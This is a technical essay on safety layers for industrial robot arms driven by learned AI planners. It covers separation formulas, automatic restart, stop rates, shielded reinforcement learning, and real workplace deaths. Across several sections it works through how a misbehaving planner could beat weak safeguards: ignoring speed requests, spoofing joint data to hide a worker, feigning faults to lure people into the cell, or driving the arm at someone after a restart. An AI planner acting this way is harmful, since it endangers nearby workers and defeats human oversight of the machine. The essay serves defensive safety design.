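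The reduced settings also take time to apply. A safety plane can trigger them when the arm comes within 2 cm of it, and they take full effect within that distance. An external input, such as a scanner signal, can also trigger them, and the arm then reaches them within 500 ms. A low signal selects the reduced settings, so a cut cable should have the same effect as a person in the scanner's field.

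For a worst case, the arm has to be assumed to stay at full speed for those 500 ms. In the illustrative cell, the worker covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm 0.75 m, so together they close 1.55 m. If the arm is still moving at 1.5 m/s when the limit takes effect, the resulting stop needs the full 1.525 m. Slowing must therefore begin when the worker is about 3.08 m away to cover a planner that ignores it completely. (The cell's 0.2 s reaction time counts once in this sum, whether it falls before the 500 ms, while the scanner detects the worker, or after.)

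A plain stop at full speed needs only 1.525 m. With graded slowing, the worker can come within about 0.8 m of a moving arm, but the arm slows down for anyone within 3 m, including people just walking past.

An integrator can avoid the 3 m zone by keeping the 1.525 m protective field active until the speed limit is in force, then switching the scanner to the smaller field. A worker who enters that 1.525 m field before the switch triggers a full stop. The outer boundary then affects only how often the arm stops, so the integrator can place it wherever production runs best. A pair of the robot's safety outputs could signal the change, but they switch when the reduced settings are "active (or initiated)", so the signal doesn't prove that the arm has slowed. The integrator therefore has to add the 500 ms before shrinking the field.

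Another option is to lower the speed limit gradually, and SEW-Eurodrive's safety function can calculate such a ramp. Suppose the limit in the illustrative cell fell from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s at 2.5 m/s², and the safety layer checked the arm's speed against it throughout. An arm that failed to slow would trigger the stop almost immediately instead of half a second later. Slowing could then begin at about 1.85 m, plus an allowance for the monitor's delay.

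Even after the limit takes effect, the arm may move slightly faster than the configured value. Universal Robots lists a tolerance of 50 mm/s for tool speed. Sizing the inner field for 0.55 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s extends it from 0.805 to 0.836 m.

### Limits on stopping time and distance

The time an arm takes to stop depends on its load and reach as well as its speed, so a speed limit alone does not determine it. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The integrator sets both limits, and the safety functions continuously reduce the arm's speed so that it can always stop within them.

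In an example from Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*, a stopping time limit of 300 ms prevents the arm from moving faster than it can stop within 300 ms. The illustrative cell brakes at 5 m/s², so this limit would cap its speed at 1.5 m/s, and a 100 ms limit would cap it at 0.5 m/s. If the arm could brake only half as hard, the 100 ms limit would cap it at 0.25 m/s.

Together with an enforced speed limit, these functions supply every term in the separation formula that depends on the planner. If v_lim, T_lim and D_lim are the limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance, including their tolerances, and M is the margin for intrusion and measurement errors, then the field must extend at least

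$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r+T_{lim}) + v_{lim}\,T_r + D_{lim} + M$$

This expression does not include a command. The tolerances of 50 ms for stopping time and 40 mm for stopping distance add 0.12 m to the field at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

Universal Robots recommends using both limits and says that integrators who do so need not verify stopping performance periodically. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how much stopping performance can matter. A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 1.90 m of separation, so a worker 2 m away appears to have 0.10 m to spare. Under the actual conditions in the example, the worker is about 0.86 m too close. Braking at roughly half strength would be enough to cause that. The paper recommends comparing live measurements, with their uncertainty, against a validated range rather than entering them in the formula as exact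 values.

If their settings are intact, Universal Robots' functions prevent any planner from keeping the arm above its reduced limits for more than half a second after the signal arrives. The reduced limits should be lower than the normal ones. The integrator still has to validate everything that happens before the signal arrives, including how quickly the scanner detects a leg and how long any external logic takes. Each external device also adds its failure probability to the robot's.

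The planner's choice of workpiece also needs checking. The robot limits speed at the elbow, the tool flange and the centres of the tool positions that the integrator has defined. If the gripper holds a part that extends half a metre past the last of these points and the wrist turns at one radian per second, the end of the part can move 0.5 m/s faster than the monitored point. An arm within its 0.5 m/s limit could then swing that end at 1 m/s. A tight limit on joint speed reduces the problem. The integrator can also define a tool position near the end of the longest part the gripper could pick up, and should test the stopping limits with the heaviest part.

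### A stop zone recalculated every tenth of a second

Stepped fields still slow or stop the arm when a person is close to the cell but far from any moving part. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tried to make the zone follow the arm, but used fixed zones in their production run. In that run, an unfenced two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on an electric-motor production line, which made 108 motors in just over five hours. The arms stopped when a neural network detected something in the inner zone, and slowed to 70% of nominal speed when it detected something only in the outer zone.

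The dynamic version puts a sphere around each link of the arm and stops the robot when something enters one. Every 0.1 s, the system recalculates each sphere's radius from the separation formula. With the study's values, which include a walking speed of 2 m/s, the radius in metres comes to

$$S = 0.486 + 0.1\,v_r$$

where v_r is the speed of the link in metres per second. A sphere around a stationary link therefore has a radius of about 0.49 m, and each additional metre per second adds only 10 cm.

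To estimate how much each safeguard slowed production, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of ten motors being made with workers present. Compared with a robot that never slowed or stopped for anybody, the dynamic zone increased production time by 11%. The fixed zones increased it by 9%, and a conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table increased it by 23%. Kim and colleagues developed the dynamic zone for robots with larger workspaces than the one in this cell, where one fixed zone would have to cover far more floor.

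The safety monitor is presented as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, so none of the formula's inputs has an established safety rating. This is more worrying for some inputs than for others.

A neural network locates the worker by estimating, ten times a second, which 5 cm cubes of space are occupied. It was trained on simulated moving boxes, which stood in for people, and on less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present. The recordings reduce false alarms. The formula allows 5 cm for sensor error, but that doesn't help if the network misses a person altogether. Before the network runs, the software labels any points inside boxes drawn around the arm as part of the robot. If a subverted planner could falsify the joint readings that position those boxes, it might get a worker labelled as part of the robot.

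The reaction time of 0.1 s is as long as one monitoring cycle. If a worker steps in just after a scan, almost all of the 0.1 s passes before the next scan, leaving almost no time to run the network and send the stop signal. Each additional 0.1 s of reaction time would add 0.2 m to the radius, because the worker keeps walking.

The stopping figures are the hardest to believe. The study uses a stopping time of 10 ms and a braking distance of 5 mm, whatever the arm's speed. To match them, an arm moving at 1 m/s would have to brake at 100 m/s², about ten times gravitational acceleration. If it braked at 5 m/s², like the illustrative arm, the radius would have to be 1.06 m instead of 0.59 m. The error would be smaller for a slower arm, but a formula that holds whatever the planner does has to cover the fastest speed the planner can command.

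These constants also make the robot's speed look less important than it is. In the current formula, speed barely changes the radius, so a planner gains little by accelerating between updates. With realistic braking, the radius would depend strongly on speed, and the spheres could shrink safely only if the safety layer enforced the lower speed. Enforced stopping limits like those on Universal Robots' arms could supply the formula's stopping terms. The zone would still need a safety-rated way to locate the worker.

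### When lower impact energy justifies a smaller field

One argument for requested slowing is that it can only help. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm moving at 0.5 m/s carries a ninth of the energy it has at 1.5 m/s. On this argument, even if the arm follows the request only some of the time, some collisions become gentler and none becomes worse.

This argument works if the protective field stays full size. In the illustrative cell, the arm still stops in time from 1.5 m/s if the planner ignores the request, because the field extends 1.525 m. If the planner complies, the arm stops with 0.72 m to spare.

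Graded slowing does not justify shrinking the field to 0.805 m. If the arm stays at 1.5 m/s while the worker walks in, they collide about 0.06 s after braking begins, even if the whole margin is counted as free space. The full-size field would have prevented this collision. At impact, the arm is still moving at nearly 1.2 m/s, with more than five times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.5 m/s.

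In Kim and colleagues' cell, staying within a contact limit can depend on the robot slowing down. They calculated a peak energy of 0.295 J for an unclamped, blunt impact at the reduced speed, which is below the thresholds they used for the hand (0.49 J), arm and torso, but well above the one for the face (0.11 J). They considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below head height, and noted that slowing to about 43% of nominal speed would satisfy that threshold too. If the arm failed to slow down and made the same movements at nominal speed, the energy would rise to about 0.60 J and exceed the hand threshold. One of the arms also carries a soldering iron, which can burn a hand at any speed.

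A smaller field can still be legitimate if contact is acceptable and the safety layer enforces the speed that makes it so. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, derive a speed limit for this case when the robot might clamp a body part:

$$v \le \frac{d}{T_s} + \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}}$$

Here T_s is the stopping time, F_max the permitted contact force, k the stiffness of the body part and m_R the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact. The first term shrinks to zero as the gap closes, leaving a speed at which contact is tolerable. In the paper's example, that speed is about 0.23 m/s for the upper arm and an effective robot mass of 14 kg. Unlike the standard separation formula, the rule has no term for the worker's walking speed.

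In Lucci and colleagues' experiment, a camera calculated how much the robot should slow and sent it a scaling factor over a standard Ethernet connection. This is a requested slowdown, but the people in the experiment didn't depend on it for their safety, because the robot, ABB's YuMi, already meets the contact limits at full speed. The researchers had to cut those limits to a tenth of their normal values for the rule to take effect. On a heavier robot, the worker's safety could depend on that message arriving and the controller acting on it.

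On some ABB robots, the company's speed-control add-in offers a cooperation mode with no protecting area. The arm slows when somebody comes near but keeps working, even if they come close enough to touch it. ABB recommends adding a safety function that limits the tool's force, in case the arm clamps somebody. In a first impact, the worker depends on the speed limit for protection, and SafeMove does not enforce that limit until 550 ms after the scanner signal.

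## Automatic restart after a protective stop

After a protective stop halts the arm, automatic restart gives the planner control of the motors again without anyone having looked at the cell. The assumption is that a clear sensor reading means nobody is close enough for the arm to hurt.

A reset and a restart are different events, though people on factory floors often use the words interchangeably. A reset restores a tripped safeguard so that the safety layer will accept a start command again. It should not move anything by itself. A restart is the renewed motion. After a safeguard trips, a restart interlock blocks that motion until somebody presses reset, even if the sensor reads clear before then. A cell with automatic restart runs without that interlock.

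Automatic restart is easiest after a category 2 stop, because the motors still have power and the arm can continue along its path from where it stopped. If a worker steps into the field for three seconds, production stops for little more than three seconds. With a restart interlock, the arm stays stopped until somebody walks to the button and presses it.

### When the standards allow it

ISO's 2016 specification let a robot resume without a manual reset in two situations. After a monitored stop, it could resume once the operator had left the shared workspace. Under speed and separation monitoring, it could resume once the distance to the operator was again at least the protective separation distance. Both conditions concern the operator's actual position, which can differ from the sensor reading.

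Most of that specification is now in Part 2 of the 2025 edition, so an integrator can still design a cell that resumes by itself when the distance is restored. ISO covers restart interlocks and reset in a separate clause under safety functions, and an annex gives guidance on implementing them. Other clauses cover unexpected restarts and people trapped inside the safeguarded space. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the interlocks and reset among the requirements that changed. Omron tells designers to work out when a reset should be manual and when it could be automatic, but does not give an answer.

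Another standard, ISO 12895, covers cells that a whole person can enter. The draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), has a clause on spaces where people can remain undetected, with separate parts for vertical detection zones and interlocked gates. IBF Solutions reports that the plan for such cells is to require a manual reset and to prevent an unintended start while anyone is inside.

US law has detailed rules for automatic starting on an older machine, the mechanical power press. In what OSHA calls presence sensing device initiation, the press starts its stroke when the operator's hands leave the light curtain. The rule bars this mode on any press where a person could walk through the curtain and stand clear of it on the dangerous side. If the safety distance or the shape of the press would let someone reach such a position, the employer must add barriers or extra sensors, which may stop a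 stroke but must never start one.

OSHA also limits what the press can do after a clear reading. Each signal permits one stroke. The operator has to reset the system if the press doesn't stroke within a set time, at most 30 seconds, or if an interruption of the sensing field has switched the automatic mode off. Plants still could not use the mode when Rockford Systems' *Technical Report on PSDI* appeared, because the rule requires validation by an outside organisation and OSHA had not recognised one.

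A press has no planner and its slide only moves down and up, so whoever permits a stroke knows what motion will follow. When a robot's sensor reads clear, the robot is allowed to make whatever motion the planner has ready.

### A clear reading and an empty cell

The argument for automatic restart is that a clear field means nobody is near the arm, and that if nobody is near, no motion the planner commands can hurt anyone. If both claims were true, automatic restart would leave the planner-independent bound intact.

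Inferring that a cell is empty because the sensor field is clear is most likely to be wrong when the sensor covers only the boundary. A light curtain across an opening detects a worker passing through it, but once the worker is inside, the beams are unbroken again and the curtain correctly reads clear, just as it would if nobody had entered. Counting people in and out helps, but two who walk in side by side may be counted as one.

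A person can fit in the small space between a machine and its light curtain without being detected. This happened in April 2013 at Matsu Alabama, a car-parts plant in Huntsville, although the machine was a press, not a robot, and a co-worker started it by hand rather than it restarting automatically. According to *Secretary of Labor v. Matsu Alabama, Inc*, a decision of OSHRC, the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, a temporary worker was leaning in to load metal blanks, with his whole body between the press and the vertical light curtain. The press came down on his hands. As he tried to pull free, he stepped back into the curtain, which stopped the press at once with his hands still inside. He lost his right hand and several fingers of his left.

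Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a reprint of a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that the plant's general manager had already proposed covering the blind spot with horizontal beams after an earlier injury, for $6,000 to $7,000. A vice president rejected the proposal and had him install a $150 safety bar instead.

Sensors that cover an area have blind spots too. The ankle-height scanner in the example cell can't detect a worker behind a loaded pallet, or one who has climbed onto the conveyor to free a jammed part. If the integrator drew the scanner's field around the robot's usual path and the planner chooses a different one, the arm may also be able to reach a person standing outside the field.

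A worker who has just left may also turn back. If the field extends the full separation distance for the arm's top speed, the arm stops in time, just as it would for anyone else who walks up to it while it is moving. A smaller restart distance can remove that protection. The separation formula requires only 0.52 m for a stationary arm in the illustrative cell, so an engineer might let the arm restart once the worker is that far away. Suppose the planner then commands full acceleration just as the worker turns back. The arm reaches 1 m/s during the 0.2 s reaction time and hits the worker 0.04 s after braking begins, still moving at 0.8 m/s, even if the whole margin counts as free space. The restart distance has to be at least 1.04 m to allow for what the planner might do before the brakes engage.

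Having nobody near the robot therefore makes any motion safe only if "near" is defined to allow for the fastest motion the planner can command, and even then a thrown part could hit someone farther away.

### Boundary checks and whole-space checks

Suppose a worker has walked through a light curtain and is standing still 1 m from the stopped arm. The curtain clears and the arm restarts. A well-behaved planner would probably continue moving the arm toward the conveyor, and the worker might only be startled, but a misbehaving planner can send the arm straight at the worker. Accelerating at 5 m/s², the arm reaches its top speed of 1.5 m/s in 0.3 s and hits the worker about half a second later. The safety layer doesn't begin a stop because nobody crosses the curtain after the restart. The separation distance doesn't help because it only sets how far the curtain is from the arm.

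The alternative is to check the whole space, and to do so continuously rather than once. Let B(t) be every place where a person could be at time t, which means everywhere the sensors detect something that might be a person, plus everywhere they can't see. Let R(t) be the space that the arm and its load occupy. The safety layer permits motion only while

$$\text{dist}\big(B(t),R(t)\big)\ \ge\ S_{max}$$

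where S_max is the separation distance for the highest speed the arm can reach before braking starts, or 1.525 m in the illustrative cell. As long as the inequality holds, the arm can still stop in time if it ceases to hold a moment later. When it fails, the arm brakes and stays still until it holds again.

This condition doesn't include the planner's command or the cell's history. A restart happens as soon as the inequality holds again, and the safety layer applies the same check then as at every other moment. Automatic restart therefore relies on the same assumptions as separation monitoring during ordinary motion and adds none about the planner.

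Automatic restart works only if the safety layer treats unseen space as occupied. Otherwise, the planner could set down a pallet that hides a worker from the scanner, and the safety layer would treat the hidden floor as empty. With this rule, a planner that blocks the scanner's view only stops the arm.

Under this approach, any permanent blind spot within 1.525 m of the arm keeps the arm from moving at all. The integrator can add a sensor that covers the blind spot or block the space so that nobody can stand there. The draft of ISO 12895 has clauses on both presence sensing and "presence-impeding obstacles". Many ordinary cells instead use a boundary sensor with a restart interlock, which costs less and protects people well if somebody checks the cell before pressing reset.

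Whole-space checking is also more sensitive to brief sensor errors if the arm restarts automatically, because a single false clear reading is enough to release it. A restart interlock prevents this by keeping the arm still until somebody presses reset. Suppose a scanner makes 25 scans a second and misses a standing worker's legs once in 100,000 scans, at random. Over ten minutes, the chance of at least one false clear reading is about one in seven. If the planner has been commanding full acceleration throughout the stop, the arm then moves immediately. Even if the next scan, 0.04 s later, detects the worker again, the arm travels about 0.29 m before it halts.

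The usual remedy is to delay the restart. If the scanner has to read clear for two continuous seconds, random errors would have to make it miss the worker 50 scans in a row, which will practically never happen. But a delay doesn't help when the worker is behind a pallet, because the scanner will miss them every time.

### What else the planner gains

A category 2 stop preserves the arm's path, but the planner can replace that path during the stop. The ordinary controller holds the path, and usually nothing in the safety layer requires the arm to finish the interrupted move. A worker who has been watching the arm move parts to the conveyor may expect it to continue and stand on the other side, where the new path may lead.

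This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile. A learned planner that processes the scene again after each stop will often choose a different motion. One that produces its actions in chunks may instead resume moves it chose before the worker shifted a fixture. A whole-space check covers both cases because it would have permitted any motion at that distance. With a boundary check, an undetected worker's safety depends on which motion the planner chooses.

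The safety layer could store the interrupted path and stop the arm if it leaves that path after a restart. This would restrict the planner's first move, but an undetected person could be standing in the stored path.

A misbehaving planner could also use restarts to approach somebody in stages, but the whole-space check limits this. If the planner drives the arm at top speed toward a worker who is standing still, the stop begins at 1.525 m and the arm halts 1 m away. The stopped arm can't restart until the worker moves back to 1.525 m, so repeating the cycle never brings it closer than 1 m to somebody who stands still.

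The same rule can leave a cell stuck when the worker has a job to finish at that spot. Integrators may then want an exception that lets the arm back away while the worker is still close. The exception is sound only if the safety layer itself verifies that every part of the arm and its load is moving away from the worker, and stops the arm otherwise. The safety layer can't rely on the planner to label a motion as a retreat, because a misbehaving planner could give any motion that label.

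A planner can also get people to enter the cell without triggering a safeguard. If it commands no motion or reports a fault, somebody will eventually come to see what is wrong. With a whole-space check, the safety layer holds the arm still while that person is close, but with a boundary sensor and automatic restart, the planner regains control of the arm as soon as the person has walked past the sensor into the cell.

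### What a manual reset adds

A boundary sensor detects a person crossing into the cell, but not whether that person is still inside. Because someone may still be inside, a restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after a crossing until another person decides that the cell is clear and presses a reset button. The planner can't override this as long as the button is wired to the safety controller and the planner's computer can't send the same signal. If the planner can send it, the cell has automatic restart even though it has a reset button.

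A reset is safe only if someone first checks that the enclosure is empty. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, on an industrial-safety website, describes the death of an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024. He entered a robot enclosure to work on a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. While he was cleaning the sensor, a co-worker reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that he was inside. The interlock had held the robot still until then, but nobody checked the enclosure before the reset.

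Distance makes such a check harder. SAFTENG's *A robot, a conveyor, two different maintenance crews, and an amputation* describes an accident at a car plant in July 2016. A contractor who had replaced a robot's motor on the first floor restarted a conveyor from the master control panel while three technicians were inspecting it on the level above. One of them had just put his hand on a belt, and he lost three fingers.

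Habit, like distance, can keep a worker from checking that a cell is empty before resetting it. A worker who resets a cell forty times a shift and finds it empty every time has little reason to look carefully the next time. A planner that causes needless stops will strengthen this habit.

Designers can make a careless reset harder. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers where to place safety-related manual controls, taking into account that someone inside the safeguarded space might reach them. If a person can press the reset button from inside, pressing it doesn't show that they have left. The draft of ISO 12895 includes a sequential, time-limited reset. In a typical version, the worker presses one button deep in the cell, where they can see the hidden corners, then walks out and presses another before a timer expires. A second person could still enter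 between the two presses.

Automatic restart can therefore be safer than a manual reset. With a sound check of the whole space, it protects a person the operator can't see better than a reset button on another floor does. In a cell with only a boundary sensor, even that remote button is much safer than no manual reset, because the planner could otherwise move the robot beside anyone who had got past the light curtain.

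### The death at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. She was troubleshooting a sensor fault when a machine started up and a robotic arm struck her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. She died of her injuries. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), the assembly line had stopped, three co-workers went in with her, and the robot "restarted abruptly".

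Neither account identifies what restarted the robot. It may have resumed by itself when the fault cleared, or somebody may have pressed a button. In the article that Portside reprinted, the display had shown a "Stud Fault" on Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck, and the robot restarted after Elsea went in with a tool to clear the fault. That would fit a robot that restarts automatically once a single sensor reads normal, but the article doesn't establish the cause either.

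The accident is weak evidence about automatic restart in particular, because the stoppage was reportedly caused by a production fault, not by a safeguard detecting a person, and none of the accounts mentions a misbehaving planner. It is much stronger evidence against assuming that a stopped robot will stay stopped, or that nobody will be inside the cell when it starts. According to the Department of Justice, workers had entered cells without isolating the power at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of their supervisors, and supervisors had done the same two other times.

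Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the US lockout rule, which requires workers to cut a machine's power and secure the switch, usually with their own padlocks, before servicing it. Lockout would have prevented the start whether a person or a sensor triggered it, and no planner can move a motor that has no power. But lockout takes time, and in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), OSHA's regional administrator said the employer "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

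Food Engineering reported a palletizer accident with a clearer trigger. A worker was removing a jammed pallet when, according to OSHA, he unknowingly activated the photo-eye sensor of the machine's elevator and became trapped between the elevator and a conveyor. The sensor's signal allowed the machine to move while the worker who had triggered it was in its path.

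## The assumption that stops are rare

When a cell restarts automatically, each stop interrupts production for only a few seconds, so a plant can tolerate many more stops. The formula for the protective separation distance has no term for how often the arm stops. It holds only if each stop ends within the distance that the integrator validated. But brakes wear, and even a very reliable stop may occasionally run long. The chance that something goes wrong over a year therefore depends on the number of stops, which the planner can influence.

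### Hard stops wear the brakes

Epson's *Designing a Safe Robot System* warns that emergency stops wear the friction plates in a robot's brakes and jolt its reduction gears, which can shorten the life of both. It puts normal brake life at about 20,000 uses, or about two years at 100 uses a day. These figures are inconsistent, because 100 uses a day adds up to 20,000 in 200 days. If the 20,000 figure is right, an arm that makes 10 hard stops a day would wear out its brakes in eight years of 250 working days. At one stop every 30 seconds of an eight-hour shift, or 960 a day, the brakes would wear out in 21 working days.

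Worn brakes take longer to stop the arm. If the arm in the illustrative cell brakes from 1.5 m/s at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 1.70 m of separation, so a field sized at 1.525 m is too short. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* recommends checking once a year how far the arm travels before it halts. Between yearly checks, the arm makes 2,500 stops at the lower rate and 240,000 at the higher one. Yaskawa's published figures for category 0 stops are also averages, so they don't give the worst case, even for a new arm.

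Stopping with the motors avoids much of this wear. According to *Robot stopping functions*, it also makes stopping distances repeatable, because they no longer depend on brake friction. But the planner can influence which kind of stop occurs, because breaking a safety limit on a Universal Robots arm removes drive power, while a scanner signal does not. A planner that keeps breaking limits therefore causes the stops that wear the hardware more.

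The brakes also have to work when the motors have no power. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* tells designers not to treat the holding brake as a safety device and to plan for its failure, because it withstands only a limited number of operations.

If a robot starts taking longer to stop, the safeguards or the layout of the cell may have to change. Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* therefore recommends periodic tests too, except in cells that rely on the enforced limits on stopping time or distance.

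### Failure rates and demand rates

Engineers rate safety hardware by its average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that prevents the safety function from doing its job. A fault that halts the arm for no reason doesn't count. Universal Robots' figure of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function means less than about a 1 in 2,800 chance of a dangerous failure over a year of 2,000 working hours.

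That figure doesn't include the number of stops. A failed function does no harm until it is needed, and frequent stops only make that happen sooner. So a planner can't push the rate of such accidents above the hardware's failure rate just by triggering thousands of stops. It can do more damage if the design relies on finding faults between stops, or if stopping wears out the hardware.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts designs into Categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories. A Category 2 design has a single channel, which test equipment checks at intervals. If the channel fails just after a test, the fault goes undetected until the next one. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in its guide to the standard that tests should therefore run at least 100 times as often as the demand rate,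 the average rate at which the safety function has to act. A ratio of 25 is acceptable as an exception and raises the probability of failure by about 10% at most. The 2023 edition of the standard keeps the terms "test rate" and "demand rate", according to a comparison by IBF.

A simplified calculation shows what happens when the demand rate turns out to be higher than the integrator assumed. Let x be the number of demands per test. If tests run at regular intervals, demands arrive at random, and the channel develops a fault that the next test would catch, the chance that a demand comes first is

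$$p = 1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}$$

Suppose the integrator expects 10 stops in an eight-hour shift and schedules 1,000 tests, one about every 29 seconds. If the stop function fails, there is then a 0.5% chance that a stop will be needed before the next test. If the planner causes 960 stops a shift, that chance rises to about 36%. Restoring 100 tests per stop would require a test every 0.3 seconds.

Under the standard, the frequency of demands doesn't matter if the equipment tests the channel at each demand and can still bring the machine to a safe state before anyone reaches the hazard. The integrator has to add the time for the test and the backup shutdown to the reaction time, which makes the protective field larger.

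Category 3 designs, such as the safety functions on Universal Robots' arms, depend much less on demand rate. They have two channels, so tests only have to find a fault in one before the other fails too, and that second failure normally takes far longer to occur than the gap between two stops. IFA cites recommendations to test some Category 3 designs at performance level d just once a year. Frequent stops can even help, because a relay that has stuck closed can typically be detected only when it is commanded to open.

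Wear still links the two rates. Makers rate contactors and similar parts by the number of switching cycles after which 10% of them will have failed dangerously. Contactors rated at one million cycles reach that point after 400 years at 2,500 stops a year, but after just over four years at 240,000. Both channels switch at every stop, so identical contactors in the two channels wear at the same rate. The standard's simplified method assumes a service life of 20 years, and at 240,000 stops a year the contactors would need replacing several times in that period.

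### A one-in-a-million overrun

Suppose that one stop in a million overruns its validated distance, at random, and that the cell works 250 days a year.

| Stops per day | Stops per year | Expected overruns per year | Average time between overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| 960 | 240,000 | 0.24 | about 4 years |

The bound for each stop is the same in both rows, and the planner can't make any single stop longer, because overruns in this example happen purely by chance. But the planner can cause more stops, and the assumption about stopping distance could fail at each one. An integrator who writes "an overrun is unlikely this year" into the safety case is therefore assuming that the planner will rarely cause stops.

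An overrun doesn't hurt anyone unless a person is close enough and still approaching. That is rare if most stops come from people briefly entering the edge of the field as they walk past, but less so if the planner causes stops by driving the arm at somebody. The one-in-a-million rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the cell with 960 stops a day wears its hardware 96 times as fast.

The safety layer can cap the expected number of overruns per year by limiting stops. If it allows 40 stops a day and then keeps the arm still until somebody has checked the cell and the robot, the expected number can't exceed 0.01 a year, as long as the one-in-a-million figure holds. A misbehaving planner can still use up the day's stops by mid-morning and halt production, but it can't keep adding more.

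### How a planner sets the stop rate

With a fixed scanner field, most stops happen because people walk into it. The planner can cause these stops only indirectly, for example by dropping parts that somebody has to pick up. With speed limits, safety planes and zones that follow the arm, the arm's own motion can trigger a stop. An erratic planner can then hit a limit again after each automatic restart. A manual reset slows this cycle because somebody has to walk to the button each time. If the integrator chooses field sizes based on observed stop rates, the planner also influences the field sizes.

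A planner can also cause many stops while working as trained. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which for a factory robot usually favours speed. Suppose that passing close to a worker saves 1 second compared with a detour, and a stop with automatic restart adds 3 seconds. The close pass is faster on average if it triggers a stop less than one time in three. If somebody has to press reset and the stop adds a minute, the close pass is faster only if it triggers a stop less than one time in 60. Automatic restart reduces the time the plant loses to each stop, and therefore also reduces the reward the planner loses by causing one.

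### Do learned policies lean on the safety layer?

The best evidence comes from experiments with a shield, a safety layer that checks each planner command and replaces any it cannot verify as safe. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a policy (the learned rule that picks the robot's next action) to move a simulated arm to a target beside a worker, whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the worker. Without it, a policy trained the same way caused dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes when the targets were random. When the worker stood in the direct path, the rate was about 25%, even in the second half of training.

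In that second task, only the policy trained with the shield learned to go around the worker. So training under a shield doesn't necessarily produce a policy that keeps going until something stops it. Collisions ended an episode early, and by preventing them the shield let the policy continue long enough to find the detour.

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found that the shield intervened in up to 7.5% of a similar policy's decisions early in training and 2.5% overall. Interventions became less frequent during training but didn't stop. If each decision lasted 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier study, 2.5% would mean 3,600 interventions in an eight-hour shift. Several consecutive interventions may belong to one stop, and a real worker isn't beside the arm all day, but 960 stops a day is plausible for a learned planner.

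A possible remedy is to penalise the policy for each intervention, but the penalty is hard to tune. Thumm and colleagues tested this in a simpler simulation, in which a small robot had to reach buttons while dodging moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the policy triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding the shield ahead of the task, and its task performance collapsed.

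Both studies report how the shield-trained policies did with the shield in place. What such a policy would do alone is a separate matter, on which *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a useful inequality. Over any fixed number of steps,

$$P(\text{harm without filter}) \le P(\text{harm with filter}) + P(\text{policy triggers filter})$$

Until the filter first steps in, the policy behaves the same with or without it, so removing the filter can add harm only in runs where it would have stepped in.

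A policy that almost never triggers its filter is therefore nearly as safe without one. In the human-robot task, the shield intervened far more often than that. An episode had up to 400 decisions, and if the shield intervened on 2.5% of them independently, it would almost certainly step in at least once per episode. The inequality then allows any probability of harm up to 100%. Real interventions cluster, which somewhat lowers the chance that an episode has at least one. Still, a harm-free record under a shield is very weak evidence that the policy would be safe without it.

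### When somebody switches the safeguard off

People switch safeguards off, which is the best argument for softer ones. The bound for a strict stop assumes that nobody disables it. If workers find the stop intolerable, a milder safeguard that they leave on may prevent more injuries.

The best figures come from DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers. Most of the 839 people who answered between 2020 and 2022 were safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they know, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. According to DGUV, a 2006 report put the share at 37% or more. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from tampering with safeguards.

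These estimates cover machines of all kinds and come from people who chose to answer a survey. The figure for robot scanners may well be lower. Only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the difference to people generally finding protective devices less of a hindrance.

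For a rough comparison, suppose there are 100 occasions, spread evenly over many cells, on which a robot arm would hit a worker if nothing stopped it. A strict stop works every time it is on, but workers have permanently disabled it in 10% of cells. A softer safeguard is always on. It fails on 2% of occasions if the planner behaves normally, but on all of them if a misbehaving planner breaks the assumption behind the softening.

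| Safeguard | Collisions, normal planner | Collisions, planner that exploits the softening |
|---|---|---|
| Strict stop, disabled in 10% of cells | 10 | 10 |
| Softer safeguard, always on | 2 | 100 |

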